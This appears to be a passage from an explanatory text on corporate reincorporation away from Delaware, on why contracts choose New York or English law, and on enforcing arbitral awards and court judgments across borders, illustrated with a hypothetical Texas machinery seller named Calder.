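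He doubts that Senate Bill 21 explains the rise, which began before the bill was announced. The rise matters for the state's budget because private companies supply about two thirds of the revenue that Delaware earns from registering companies, so that revenue can grow even if some well-known companies leave.

### Who leaves, and why

Of the 16 companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and June 2025, ten had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. Such a shareholder has the most to gain from weaker rules on controlling shareholders and can often approve the move alone. *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) reports that 97% of votes favoured the move. Dell's founder, Michael Dell, held 78% of the votes.

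Texas and Nevada both offer managers more protection than Delaware does. ISS notes that a Nevada company can excuse its directors from liability even for disloyalty. Texas lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of its shares, up to 3%. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold after moving to Texas. Tesla was worth about $582 billion on the day it left Delaware. At that value, a shareholder would have needed about $17 billion of stock to bring the kind of suit Tornetta brought with nine shares.

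All this fits Cary's theory, but companies without a controlling shareholder have to persuade outside investors, which changes what they ask for. Vinson & Elkins' *Lone Star Ambitions* describes how the oil company Exxon Mobil and the trucking company ArcBest proposed moving to Texas but declined the 3% limit, saying they wanted to preserve shareholders' existing rights. Exxon's proposal passed with 71% and ArcBest's with 63%. Investors had some of the influence Winter expected, although they used it more through votes than through share prices.

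Exxon's move often appears in accounts of DExit, but the company had been in New Jersey for 144 years and took nothing from Delaware.

Counts of the 2026 votes differ for similar reasons. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported partway through the season that 17 companies had sought to move from Delaware to Texas and that investors had approved 11 of the moves. *Reincorporations* (Dunshee, 2026) cites a count of 12 companies that voted between April and June on moving to Texas from any state. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, supported all but one.

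Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* reports that nearly all the year's proposals to change state of incorporation had passed by the end of June. An exception was the aircraft maker Archer Aviation, whose plan to move to Texas won only 31% support. Alliance Advisors expects moves to Texas to remain limited for now to companies with ties there or high insider ownership.

Companies also want to avoid Delaware's franchise tax. Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, in *The State of US Reincorporations*, examined 16 reincorporation proposals from the second half of 2025, ten of them to leave Delaware. Half the proposals cited Delaware's taxes and fees, and 81% cited the legal environment. The travel website TripAdvisor told its shareholders that it had paid Delaware about $250,000 in a year and would pay Nevada less than $2,000.

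Edwards and Chatman's *DExit for Dollars*, presented on Legal Theory Blog (2026), suggests valuing Delaware's franchise tax as if a company will pay it forever. At a discount rate of 8%, $250,000 a year is then worth about $3.1 million today. That is more than 1% of the value of a $250 million company, but only about 0.001% of the value of Dell, which is worth $258 billion. The tax may therefore explain why some smaller companies leave Delaware, but not why the largest do.

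The professors add that Texas taxes business done in the state regardless of where a company is incorporated. Calder already pays that tax on its Houston operations, so reincorporating in Texas would save it the Delaware tax without adding a new one.

Calder would have to weigh that saving against a thinner and less settled body of law. In November 2026, Texas voters replaced all three judges on the appeals court that hears business cases and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the trial judges of the state's new business court in 2028. Newsday's columnist expects this to strengthen Delaware. Texas earns so little from incorporations that its next legislature would lose almost no revenue by changing the rules that attracted these companies. For a company without a controlling shareholder, the uncertainty in Texas and Delaware's body of precedent are probably better reasons to stay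 in Delaware than any proven effect on its share price.

### Leaving one state for another

Moving a company's incorporation to another state is mostly paperwork once shareholders agree. The company files a conversion in both states and continues as the same legal person, with the same property, contracts and debts. Delaware used to require every shareholder's consent to such a conversion, but since 2022 it has let holders of a majority of the voting shares approve one.

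Delaware's courts have not tried to stop companies from leaving. When shareholders challenged TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in February 2025 that the directors did not have to prove the move was fair. Nevada's weaker liability rules might help the directors in a future lawsuit, but the court considered that benefit too speculative to count as a conflict of interest.

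Companies can therefore bargain with Delaware, and Senate Bill 21 shows how much they can get. But their leverage comes from threatening to move to another state's register. ISS counted 18 companies that proposed to leave in the first half of 2025. Twelve chose Nevada, two Florida, one Texas and one Indiana. The other two chose the Cayman Islands, a British territory that also registers companies for a fee.

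All of them would still have a government that keeps their entry in a register, a statute that separates their property from their owners', and judges who apply it. When Tesla moved to Texas, it gave up the Court of Chancery but kept its legal personality, because Texas law provided it from the day of the move. If Calder gave up its Delaware charter without getting one elsewhere, it would have to pay its creditors, distribute what was left to its shareholders and cease to exist.

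## Why contracts name New York or English law

Delaware law governs how Calder's shareholders vote and what its directors owe them, but not the sale to São Paulo. Most legal systems let the two sides of a business contract choose which law applies to it, and Calder and its buyer chose New York's.

### How a governing-law clause works

Suppose Calder promises machines that fill 200 cartons a minute, but they fill only 170. The buyer wants to return them and recover the profit it lost while its production line stood idle. If the contract covers neither remedy, the governing law determines whether the buyer is entitled to either.

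Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, the chosen law determines how to interpret the contract, whether each side has performed, what follows from a breach and when a claim expires. The court still follows its own procedure, so a London judge can run a trial under English rules and decide the case under New York law, if necessary after hearing New York lawyers as expert witnesses.

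Without a choice-of-law clause, the judge has to work out which law applies. Under Rome I, the law of the seller's home normally governs a sale of goods, so for a Texas seller, a court using those rules would start from Texas law. A court elsewhere may use another test, and the outcome could then depend on who sued first and where.

Coyle and Drahozal (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Clauses in International Supply Contracts*, read 157 contracts between suppliers and buyers, nearly all with one American side and one foreign side. More than half excluded the chosen state's conflict-of-laws principles, its rules for deciding which law applies, so that those rules could not send the dispute to another country's law. Taken literally, this wording also excludes the New York statute that makes a choice of New York law enforceable, because that statute is itself a conflict-of-laws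 rule. In 29 of the contracts, the drafters avoided this problem by excluding only rules that lead to another state's law.

A more common gap concerns claims outside the contract. If the São Paulo buyer alleges that Calder lied before the signing about the machines' speed, a court might decide that fraud claim under Brazilian law even though New York law governs the contract. Four fifths of the clauses that Coyle and Drahozal read did not address such claims.

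### Why courts honor the choice

American courts usually honor the parties' choice of law. They refuse if the chosen law would offend a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute and whose law would have applied without the clause. Some courts have also required the deal to have a reasonable connection with the chosen state.

In 1984 New York removed most of that uncertainty for large deals with section 5-1401. Calder's $4 million sale is well above the statute's $250,000 threshold. The statute excludes contracts for labor or personal services and those for personal, family or household services (New York State Senate). A companion statute, *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1402* (Public.Law), lets anyone sue a foreign company or foreign state in New York if the deal is worth at least $1 million, the parties chose New York law and the foreign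 party agreed to submit to the state's courts. Other New York statutes that restrict lawsuits against outsiders do not prevent such a suit. Calder could have chosen New York's courts but preferred arbitration in London.

*The Market for Contracts* (Miller and Eisenberg, 2009) describes New York as actively competing with other places to supply law and courts to large companies. New York has no equivalent of Delaware's franchise tax on the contracts that use its law, so it benefits mainly through the work that goes to New York lawyers.

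English courts apply Rome I too, because Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The current British version still lets the parties choose the law that governs their contract. It sets no minimum contract value and requires no connection with England. The parties may choose a law for only part of the contract and may change their choice later.

### Where the choice stops

Under Rome I, when everything about a deal except the choice of law is in one country, that country's rules that the parties cannot waive still apply. Two French companies with a purely French deal therefore cannot escape those rules by choosing English law. Consumers and employees get more protection. A worker in Lyon whose contract names New York law keeps the protections that French law does not let her waive.

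Some rules apply whatever the contract says because a country regards them as crucial to its political, social or economic order. Export bans and currency controls are typical. A court always applies its own country's rules of this kind. It may also give effect to those of the country where the contract must be performed, if they make performance illegal there. If Brazil banned the import of Calder's machines, a court could take the ban into account even though the contract names New York law. Courts can also refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would plainly offend their own public policy.

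New York's statute gives less weight to other states' rules. In the Louisiana case described earlier, it prevailed over a Louisiana statute that requires the state's courts to disregard clauses putting insurance contracts under another state's law. The owners of storm-damaged buildings had sued their insurer in Louisiana, but the insurance contract named New York's courts as well as its law, and the insurer had the case moved there. A writer on the Transnational Litigation Blog objects that New York's statute lets private parties evade laws that other states consider fundamental, but accepts that its results are much easier to predict than those of the ordinary test.

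In that case, the clause naming New York's courts mattered as much as the clause naming its law, because section 5-1401 binds only judges who follow New York's rules. Brazilian courts have traditionally been doubtful about contracts that choose foreign law, but Brazil's arbitration statute expressly allows it, so Calder has a good reason to combine New York law with arbitration.

### A Venezuelan bond under New York law

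Investors who lend to a foreign government, or to a company it owns, have a particular reason to want another country's law, because the government can change its own. In 2012 Greece passed a statute that let a majority of creditors impose losses on everyone who held its Greek-law bonds. It could not rewrite its English-law bonds that way, and it paid some holders of those bonds in full after they refused its offer.

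New York law gave slower protection to the creditors of Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), Venezuela's state oil company. In 2016 PDVSA offered to exchange its bonds due in 2017 for new bonds due in 2020. The new bonds named New York law, and as security PDVSA pledged 50.1% of Citgo Holding, through which it owned an American refining business. Creditors exchanged about $2.8 billion of the old bonds. Venezuela's National Assembly had objected, arguing that the constitution required its approval for contracts of public interest.

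In 2019 the United States recognized Juan Guaidó, an opposition leader, as Venezuela's interim president. A PDVSA board he appointed asked a federal court in New York to declare the bonds void. The judge applied New York law and ruled for the bondholders. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether New York law was the right law to apply.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *An Answer to the Billion-Dollar Choice-of-Law Question* (2024) explains the reply. Section 5-1401 contains an exception for certain rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute that American states share. Under one of those rules, the law of the issuer's home jurisdiction determines whether a security is valid, and the parties cannot contract out of it. Venezuelan law therefore determined whether PDVSA had the power to issue the bonds and had followed the required procedure. New York law covered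 everything else, including the consequences if the bonds were invalid. News outlets reported that the bonds' price fell steeply in the days after the reply.

The bondholders still won. In September 2025 the trial judge found the bonds valid under Venezuelan law as well, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Southern District of New York Holds that PDVSA's 2020 Bonds are Valid* (2025). *U.S. court of appeals confirms validity of PDVSA 2020 bonds* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court agreed on October 27, 2026, and held that the deal had not needed the Assembly's approval. It also quotes a public-law attorney who says the lawsuit had in practice kept creditors from taking the Citgo shares since 2019.

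New York courts sometimes apply another jurisdiction's law. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Longrunning Litigation Against Argentina* describes a suit against Argentina over the bylaws of the oil company YPF. The New York judges applied Argentine law because the bylaws required it and because the law of the place where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs. The appeals court reversed the $16.1 billion judgment in March 2026.

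### What companies choose

In *The Flight to New York*, Eisenberg and Miller (2009) examined 2,882 contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over several months of 2002. New York law governed 46% of them. Financing contracts chose it far more often than any other law, while companies seldom chose Delaware law except for mergers and a type of business trust. Only 39% of the contracts named a court, and 41% of those chose New York, the most common choice.

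Sanga (2013), in *Choice of Law*, analyzed a far larger set, nearly a million contracts that companies filed with the SEC between 1996 and 2012. About half had a governing-law clause, and 27.3% of those named New York law. This share is probably lower because employee share plans and employment agreements made up more than a third of Sanga's contracts, and Eisenberg and Miller had found that employment agreements do not cluster around any one state's law.

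Two smaller studies looked at cross-border deals. Mark Weidemaier, a law professor, reviewed 402 commercial agreements, about 40% of them international. Coyle and Drahozal examined 157 supply contracts from filings made between 2011 and 2015.

| Study | Contracts | New York | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg and Miller | All types, 2002 | 46% | 15% | just under 8% |
| Sanga | All types, 1996–2012 | 27.3% | 12.4% | 10.5% |
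| Weidemaier | International only, 2000–2012 | 17.9% | 9.8% | 17% |
| Coyle and Drahozal | International supply, filed 2011–2015 | 38% | 10% | 10% |

Of the supply contracts, 99% had a governing-law clause, 55% provided for arbitration and 36% named a court. Calder's contract is therefore fairly typical, although nearly half of the sample came from the pharmaceutical industry. All the contracts in the table come from SEC filings, and companies file only the contracts they consider important. Most of the filers are American, so the table is of little use for studying English law. In the supply contracts, England tied with Delaware and California at 15 each.

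The ranking was different in a sample that Gilles Cuniberti studied, in which more than half the parties were European companies. As Coyle and Drahozal recount, he examined 4,427 cases that came before the arbitration court of the International Chamber of Commerce between 2007 and 2012 and counted how often the parties had chosen the law of a country with no connection to either of them. They chose English law in this way in 11.2% of the contracts and Swiss law in 9.9%, compared with 3.6% for all the American states together. In a later study of four arbitration centers with Asian business, Cuniberti found that American, English and Singapore law accounted for about 85% of the contracts. English law was widely used at all four centers, while the popularity of the other two varied more between centers.

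These counts predate Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU, so they cannot show whether companies have since turned away from English law. Leaving gave companies little legal reason to do so, because Rome I lets the parties to a contract choose the law of any country, and courts in the EU still apply English law when a contract names it. Leaving did more to complicate the enforcement of English judgments in the EU. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, still prepared for some demand to switch. In 2018 it added French-law and Irish-law versions of its standard contract for derivatives, which are trades whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

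### Strict enforcement

One explanation for New York's popularity is that its judges hold companies to what they signed. In *Bargains Bicoastal*, Miller (2010) compared New York's contract law with that of California, which he considers its most natural competitor. He found that New York courts strictly enforce bargains and resist attempts to rewrite them later, while California courts are more willing to adjust a contract for reasons of fairness, morality or public policy.

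Suppose a loan agreement sets repayment for March 1, and the borrower says both sides understood the date as a target. A New York judge who finds the wording clear will normally refuse to consider the parties' earlier conversations. A California judge will at least look at them before deciding whether the wording is clear. Scholars such as Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argue that companies with good lawyers prefer the New York approach because they can write down what they want and save the cost of arguing later about what each side meant.

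For *Context Matters*, Kostritsky (2015) interviewed 15 merger specialists and surveyed the 812 lawyers who had worked on 343 merger agreements from the first half of 2011, of whom 109 replied. Half of those who compared New York with Delaware thought the two equally strict, about 36% considered New York stricter, and 14% Delaware. When lawyers ranked their reasons for choosing New York law, its contract rules were the most common first choice, but only 21 of 64 ranked them first. One interviewee said that if New York had an unwelcome rule, the firm would keep New York law and write a clause to avoid the rule.

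Kostritsky concludes that a preference for strict interpretation does not drive the choice of law. Her survey is better evidence about New York and Delaware than about New York and California, which Miller compared. Lawyers she interviewed did name California as a state to avoid, partly because it refuses to enforce many agreements not to work for a competitor. Merger agreements are also unusual, because they raise questions of company law on which Delaware's judges are the experts.

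The contract counts raise a different problem for Miller's explanation. California was almost level with New York in Weidemaier's international agreements, so many companies evidently accept its law. The parties in Cuniberti's cases chose Swiss law nearly as often as English law, although Swiss judges look for what the parties really meant and apply a general duty of good faith. Strictness may help New York win large American financing deals, but it does not explain what companies in the rest of the world choose.

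### Neutral ground

If Calder and its buyer choose the law of a third place instead of Texas or Brazil, neither has a home advantage. Almost half of the supply contracts (72 of 157) named the law of a place with no connection to either side. Of those 72, 46 named New York law, ten named English law and five named Swiss law.

Companies look for a third law because they want neutrality, but dozens of countries could provide one. New York law also isn't entirely neutral between a Texan seller and a Brazilian buyer, since New York is in the seller's country. The buyer may accept it because it knows the law from earlier deals, or because Calder has more bargaining power.

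Sanga explains New York's lead by a network effect, in which a law becomes more useful as more companies use it. Klausner proposed the same effect for Delaware's corporate law. Sanga attributes the growing use of Delaware and Nevada law to the tendency of companies already incorporated in those states to name the same state in their contracts. He calls the evidence for both explanations suggestive. Most of the lawyers who answered Kostritsky put New York's volume of decided cases among their top three reasons for choosing its law, which fits Sanga's explanation for New York.

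The network effect is especially strong in finance. ISDA's standard contract has long offered a choice between English and New York law. A bank that promises to pay Calder if interest rates rise will usually buy matching protection from another bank. If a court read the two contracts differently, the bank could owe Calder money that it couldn't collect from the other bank. Using the same form under the same law reduces that risk, which gives each new user a reason to accept the form unchanged.

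### Copied clauses

Habit may explain much of the choice, which clients seldom make themselves. In Kostritsky's survey, 68 of 100 lawyers attributed at least 70% of the decision to the law firm. Clients cared more about where they might have to litigate, and most of the lawyers thought that the choice of court influenced the choice of law. Firms save time by always using the same clause, and they can't easily charge clients for reconsidering one that will probably never matter.

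Contracts show clear signs of copying. One example is the clause excluding the United Nations sales convention, which appears in Calder's contract. Coyle looked at more than five thousand contracts that mentioned the convention and found that 99% did so to exclude it. In about 70% of those, the exclusion was unnecessary because the convention would not have applied anyway.

*Why Are (Some) New York Governing Law Provisions Longer and Less Intelligible*, by Choi, Scott and Gulati, examines how drafters of government bonds responded to legal developments in Europe and the United States in 2009. These developments created a risk that the usual governing-law clause would not cover claims outside the contract, such as fraud. Experts on both sides of the Atlantic urged lawyers to revise the clause. Drafters of English-law bonds quickly and almost universally added an express reference to "non-contractual"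 matters. None of the New York-law bonds contained that express wording up to 2020, when the data end.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how law firms work. Several large English firms employ lawyers to follow legal changes and update the firms' documents, while most American firms revise contracts deal by deal. They call the evidence preliminary. It covers one clause in one kind of bond, and the legal developments of 2009 differed between the two places. But if New York's appeal depended on careful drafting that judges enforce literally, one might expect its users to have fixed a known defect in the clause that selects New York law.

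Kostritsky doubts that lawyers copy governing-law clauses without thinking. Nearly all her respondents had chosen Delaware law at least once, and 63% had also chosen New York's, so they do vary the clause. She also takes their willingness to answer a 24-question survey as a sign that they had thought about the subject. That argument is weak, because lawyers who never think about governing law were probably among the roughly 700 who did not reply. Her view that lawyers give the choice moderate thought seems about right for mergers but may overstate it for routine contracts.

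### What switching would cost

If habit explains much of the choice, New York law is worth less to its users than its market share suggests. Calder could put Delaware or English law in its next sales contract by changing a few words, and few of its disputes would end differently. Calder would pay for some legal advice and might have to reassure the buyer. Kostritsky's respondents were comfortable with both New York and Delaware law, slightly more with Delaware's.

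Banks and bond issuers would find it harder to switch. The parties to an existing contract can change its governing law only by agreement, and a bond may have thousands of holders. A bank that moved its contract with Calder to Irish law would also have to move the matching contract, or accept the risk that the two no longer match. Each bank might be willing to switch if all the others did, yet have good reason not to go first. A choice made out of habit can become hard to change once other people's contracts depend on it.

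All these alternatives are the laws of other states. Companies could choose rules that belong to no single country, but they rarely do. The UN sales convention comes close to this, and fewer than 1% of the supply contracts expressly adopted it. Drahozal's earlier research, which Coyle and Drahozal cite, also found that parties to international contracts rarely choose anything other than national law. Calder could switch from New York law to English law and still have centuries of decided cases to rely on, with courts adding more every week. A set of rules written for AI traders, or for anyone else who wanted to avoid national law, would start without decided cases or courts to add to them.

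## How courts and arbitration make a debtor pay

New York law determines what the São Paulo buyer owes Calder, but the buyer can know what it owes and still not pay. Suppose it takes delivery of the machines, pays $3 million and ignores the invoice for the last $1 million. Calder's next step depends on what the contract says about disputes.

### Collecting through a court

If the contract had named New York's courts instead of arbitration in London, Calder would file a complaint describing the sale and the missing payment, and have the papers delivered to the buyer. The judge could decide from the documents alone if the facts were clear, or hold a trial if the buyer said, for example, that the machines ran too slowly. If the buyer never responded, the judge could rule in its absence. If Calder won, the judgment would be for $1 million plus interest, normally 9% a year in New York.

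If the buyer still did not pay, Calder would have to find property that the buyer owned. New York lets a creditor's lawyer question the debtor and its banks under oath about the debtor's property, a step called discovery of assets. The lawyer can also serve a notice that forbids a bank from releasing the debtor's money. A sheriff can then collect the money from the account, or seize the debtor's goods and auction them.

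These powers are limited abroad. New York's highest court ruled in *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009) that a judge with authority over a bank can order it to bring a debtor's share certificates into the state from another country. But in *Motorola v. Standard Chartered* (2014), the same court refused to make a bank's New York branch freeze deposits at its foreign branches. If the buyer banks only in São Paulo, Calder has to ask Brazil to recognize its judgment. The US Constitution requires Texas to honor a New York judgment, but no such rule binds Brazil.

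### Collecting through arbitration

Calder's actual contract provides for arbitration, so Calder sends its claim to the arbitration institution named in the contract. If the buyer sues in São Paulo first, the Brazilian judge should turn the case away. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, explains that the New York Convention requires courts to hold parties to their agreement to arbitrate.

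Each side usually names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The three read written arguments, hear witnesses in private and issue an award. *We'll See You in . . . Court!* (Nyarko, 2018) puts the average cost of arbitrators and administration at about $450,000 for a $20 million dispute at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), excluding lawyers' fees.

Calder has to go to a state court only if the buyer then refuses to pay. UNCTAD's *Recognition and Enforcement of Arbitral Awards*, a United Nations course, explains that because arbitrators are private persons, national courts have to take part when a debtor does not comply voluntarily.

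Calder may need a judge much earlier than that. In *An Empirical Survey of International Commercial Arbitration Cases*, Korzun and Lee classify "border crossings", their term for the occasions when national courts become involved in an arbitration. Because Calder's arbitration has its seat in London, English courts handle most of these. If the buyer refuses to name an arbitrator and the contract offers no other solution, an English judge can appoint one.

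The buyer may also try to empty its accounts before the award arrives. Arbitrators have no authority over its bank, which never agreed to the arbitration. An English judge can issue a freezing order if Calder has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the buyer will put its property out of reach. Calder must promise to compensate the buyer if the order later proves unjustified. A bank in England that knows of the order and helps the buyer break it is in contempt of court. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), however, the US Supreme Court ruled that American federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated property before judgment in an ordinary claim for money.

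Witnesses raise a similar problem. An English court can compel a person in Britain to testify before the arbitrators, but the buyer might want to question a former Calder engineer in Houston. A US statute lets federal judges gather evidence for foreign tribunals, but the Supreme Court held in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) that the statute does not cover private arbitration, so the buyer would depend on the engineer agreeing to testify.

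English courts can also set the award aside if the arbitrators had no jurisdiction or if a serious irregularity caused substantial injustice. English law allows some appeals, but only on points of English law. If the arbitrators misread New York law on packaging machines, the buyer cannot appeal in London on that ground.

Companies choose a seat of arbitration partly for its courts. In Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 34% of respondents named London among their preferred seats, 31% named Singapore and 31% named Hong Kong. Interviewees' reasons included local courts' support for arbitration, a neutral legal system and a good record of enforcement.

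### The New York Convention

Calder takes its London award to Brazil under the Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, signed in New York in 1958. *Contracting States*, a page on a website devoted to the convention, lists 172 parties, including Brazil, Britain, Morocco and the United States. The few countries still outside it in September 2026 included Chad, Libya, Namibia and North Korea (UNCITRAL, 2026).

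The *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (Centre for International Law, 1958) requires Calder, as the creditor, to supply only the award and the arbitration agreement, as originals or certified copies, with translations if necessary. Brazil may not charge substantially higher fees or impose substantially harder conditions for enforcing a foreign award than for enforcing a Brazilian one.

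The buyer then has to prove one of five things under Article V if it wants the court to refuse:

- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The buyer did not receive proper notice or could not present its case.
- The arbitrators decided something that the parties had not submitted to them.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had none, from the law of the seat.
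- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has suspended it or set it aside.

The Brazilian court may also refuse on its own initiative if Brazilian law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate Brazil's public policy. It may not refuse because the arbitrators made an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. The rule on capacity could be an obstacle for a claimant that no state treats as a legal person, but Calder's Delaware certificate shows that it is one.

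The choice of seat also affects enforcement. Many members, including Britain, China and the United States, have promised to enforce awards only if they were made in another member state. Calder would therefore take a risk by agreeing to arbitrate in Libya, which is not a member.

A country may also enforce more awards than the convention requires. In the *Putrabali* case, London arbitrators had excused a French buyer from paying for a cargo of pepper lost at sea. An English court set aside part of that award, and the arbitrators then ordered the buyer to pay. France's highest court still gave effect to the original award in 2007, reasoning that an international award does not belong to any one state's legal system. In the survey by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case, 61% of the arbitration users surveyed said other countries should not enforce an award that courts at the seat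 had annulled or suspended. One interviewee accepted that a functioning system would sometimes let a bad annulment stand.

### How often courts refuse and debtors pay

*Empirical Analysis of National Court Enforcement* (Alford, Baltag and colleagues, 2022) examined decisions in Kluwer's commercial database from 74 jurisdictions between January 2010 and June 2020. Courts enforced the arbitration award in 73% of 553 cases. In another 504 cases, the losing party asked a court to set the award aside, and 23% succeeded. Lawyers often estimate that national courts enforce more international awards than this, about 90%.

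Drahozal, Childress and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging and Enforcing International Arbitral Awards in U.S. Federal Courts*, argue that databases of this kind give a distorted picture. Publishers collect decisions that help lawyers with research, and a judge who approves an award without difficulty writes little worth collecting. The researchers instead searched the federal courts' dockets and found 960 petitions filed between 2011 and 2019 to confirm, enforce or set aside an award. Fewer than a tenth had produced an opinion in the Kluwer database.

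Refusals were much rarer in this larger set. The team's summary for Wolters Kluwer, *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?*, separates two kinds:

| Petitions that failed, or awards that a court set aside | All decided petitions | Petitions that the loser contested |
|---|---|---|
| On substantive grounds in the convention or US arbitration law | 3.3% | 5.7% |
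| On substantive or procedural grounds | 8.0% | 14.6% |

For awards made outside the United States, the last of these figures rises to 26.9%. The team warns against reading this as bias. A US court may have no authority over a foreign debtor that agreed to arbitrate in London, so the team suggests that contracts include consent to US jurisdiction. If Calder's buyer had a bank account in New York, such a clause could be worth having. These figures cover only US federal courts, so they don't show what a Brazilian court would do, but they suggest that the 73% from published decisions is too low.

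A creditor needs a court's help only if the loser doesn't pay. Mondaq (2008) described a 2008 survey of companies in which only 11% of cases required enforcement proceedings. In *Complying in the Shadow of the Award*, Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of claim against ICC awards and court records instead of relying on people's memories. They calculated that at most 74.2% of losers in arbitrations with a US seat complied without a court case. The true share could be lower, because some creditors who never went to court may have given up on being paid.

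Respondents to the 2025 survey were more pessimistic. Asked how often private debtors comply voluntarily, 40% said "often" or "almost always", 44% said "sometimes", and 16% said "rarely" or "never". Some interviewees said they had answered from general impressions, which one bad experience can distort. Voluntary payment was more common when the award recorded a settlement between the parties. States had a slightly worse reputation for voluntary compliance than private debtors.

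Rogers and colleagues also question whether such payments are really "voluntary". They found that losers often pay after the creditor has gone to court but before anyone forces them to. In the federal dockets, the losing side did not contest the outcome of 59% of the petitions. A creditor may file a petition even when it expects payment, because US law gives it only three years to have an award confirmed, while the resulting judgment can remain enforceable for five to ten years or longer.

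### The weaker rules for court judgments

If Calder had a New York judgment instead of an award, it could not rely on a treaty with 172 parties to enforce it abroad. Each country would apply its own law. An English court would treat the judgment as a debt on which Calder could sue, provided the buyer had been present in New York or had accepted its courts' jurisdiction. Some countries enforce a foreign judgment only if the country that issued it would enforce theirs. Brazil is fairly open to foreign judgments. Its Superior Court of Justice recognizes them under national law, with formal checks much like those it applies to awards.

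Two treaties from the Hague Conference, an organization of states that tries to align their private law, have narrowed the gap. The 2005 Choice of Court Convention covers judgments from a court that the parties named as the only place to sue. It binds 38 states and the European Union, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update March 2026* (2026).

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 goes further than the 2005 convention. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains that it covers many judgments where the contract named no court, and also those under asymmetric clauses, which banks like. For example, a London bank's loan contract may let the bank sue a French borrower in any country whose courts have jurisdiction but let the borrower sue only in London. The 2019 convention also covers consumer and employment contracts, which the 2005 one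 leaves out.

The HCCH 2019 Judgments Convention took effect for the United Kingdom on July 1, 2025. The UK had at first ratified it only for England and Wales, but Celis (2025), in *The HCCH 2019 Judgments Convention enters into force for the United Kingdom*, notes that the government added Scotland and Northern Ireland before that date. Joining the convention partly reversed the harm that leaving the EU had done to the enforcement of English judgments in Europe.

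The convention will take time to fix this problem. Its text, which *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024) copied into UK law, applies only if the lawsuit began when the convention was already in effect between the two countries. A London judgment in a case filed in May 2025 therefore cannot be enforced in Paris under the convention. The convention also excludes some subjects, including defamation and most intellectual property disputes.

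The convention's limited membership is a bigger constraint. HCCH's status table, *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2025), lists 33 contracting parties, 27 of which are the EU and its members other than Denmark. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and Brazil is not on the list, so the convention can't be used to enforce a Houston court's judgment in São Paulo, or the reverse.

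### How common arbitration is

An award is thus easier to enforce abroad than a judgment in most of the world. Of the 2,402 people who answered the 2025 survey, 87% preferred arbitration for cross-border disputes, with 39% wanting it alone and 48% wanting to combine it with other methods such as mediation. Interviewees valued worldwide enforceability most. But the survey draws heavily on people who work in arbitration, and respondents' preferences may differ from what companies sign.

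Nyarko found that published estimates of the share of international contracts with an arbitration clause ranged from 15% to 90%. Some came from arbitration institutions or from small samples with no explanation of how they were chosen. Results also varied among careful researchers. Eisenberg and Miller found arbitration clauses in 20% of 272 international contracts from 2002, while Weidemaier found them in 61% of 136 contracts filed between 2000 and 2012. Coyle and Drahozal found them in 55% of supply contracts.

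Nyarko collected 507,852 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2016. He trained software on about 5,000 hand-labeled paragraphs, then used it to search the rest for clauses about disputes. Among the international contracts, which were about a tenth of the total, 25% provided for arbitration and 34% named a court.

Companies mainly chose arbitration when the other side came from a country whose courts might not enforce an American judgment. They were much more likely to name an American court when the other country's courts had a good reputation. Nyarko concludes that arbitration is a second-best substitute for good courts. This only partly fits Calder's case, because Brazil recognizes foreign judgments. But a cautious lawyer in Houston might still prefer to rely on a treaty rather than Brazil's national rules.

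Like the other samples taken from company filings, Nyarko's over-represents the United States and unusual deals. Arbitration was more common where no American company took part, and most common in joint venture agreements, 44% of which used it. No single percentage can describe all international trade. The ICC received 881 arbitration cases in 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Revista Română de Arbitraj, Volume 20, Issue 1* (2026), but case numbers don't measure how many contracts provide for arbitration, because most contracts never lead to a dispute.

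### What a claim is worth

Before it spends money on either route, Calder has to estimate what its claim is worth. Call the amount owed 100. Calder has a 70% chance of winning, expects to collect 80% of whatever it wins, and will spend 10 on lawyers and fees, win or lose. The value of the claim is

0.7 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 46.

If the buyer has no property that a court can seize, the collectable share falls to zero and the claim is worth minus 10. Better evidence would not help, because even a certain win would bring in nothing. With a 70% chance of winning, Calder needs to collect about 14% of the debt to cover its costs.

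Delay also reduces the value of a claim. If Calder pays its costs now but collects only after three years, and it discounts future money at 8% a year, the claim is worth about 34 instead of 46. Small claims may not be worth pursuing, because costs rarely shrink in proportion to the debt. If Calder had to spend the same 10 to pursue a claim of 15, it would lose 1.6 on average.

The buyer can do the same arithmetic. It expects to lose 56 on average, plus its own costs. If those are also 10, the dispute will cost it 66, so both sides gain from any settlement between 46 and 66. If the buyer has nothing to seize, it knows that Calder would lose money by suing, so it has no legal reason to offer anything. It might still pay to protect its reputation or to get spare parts.

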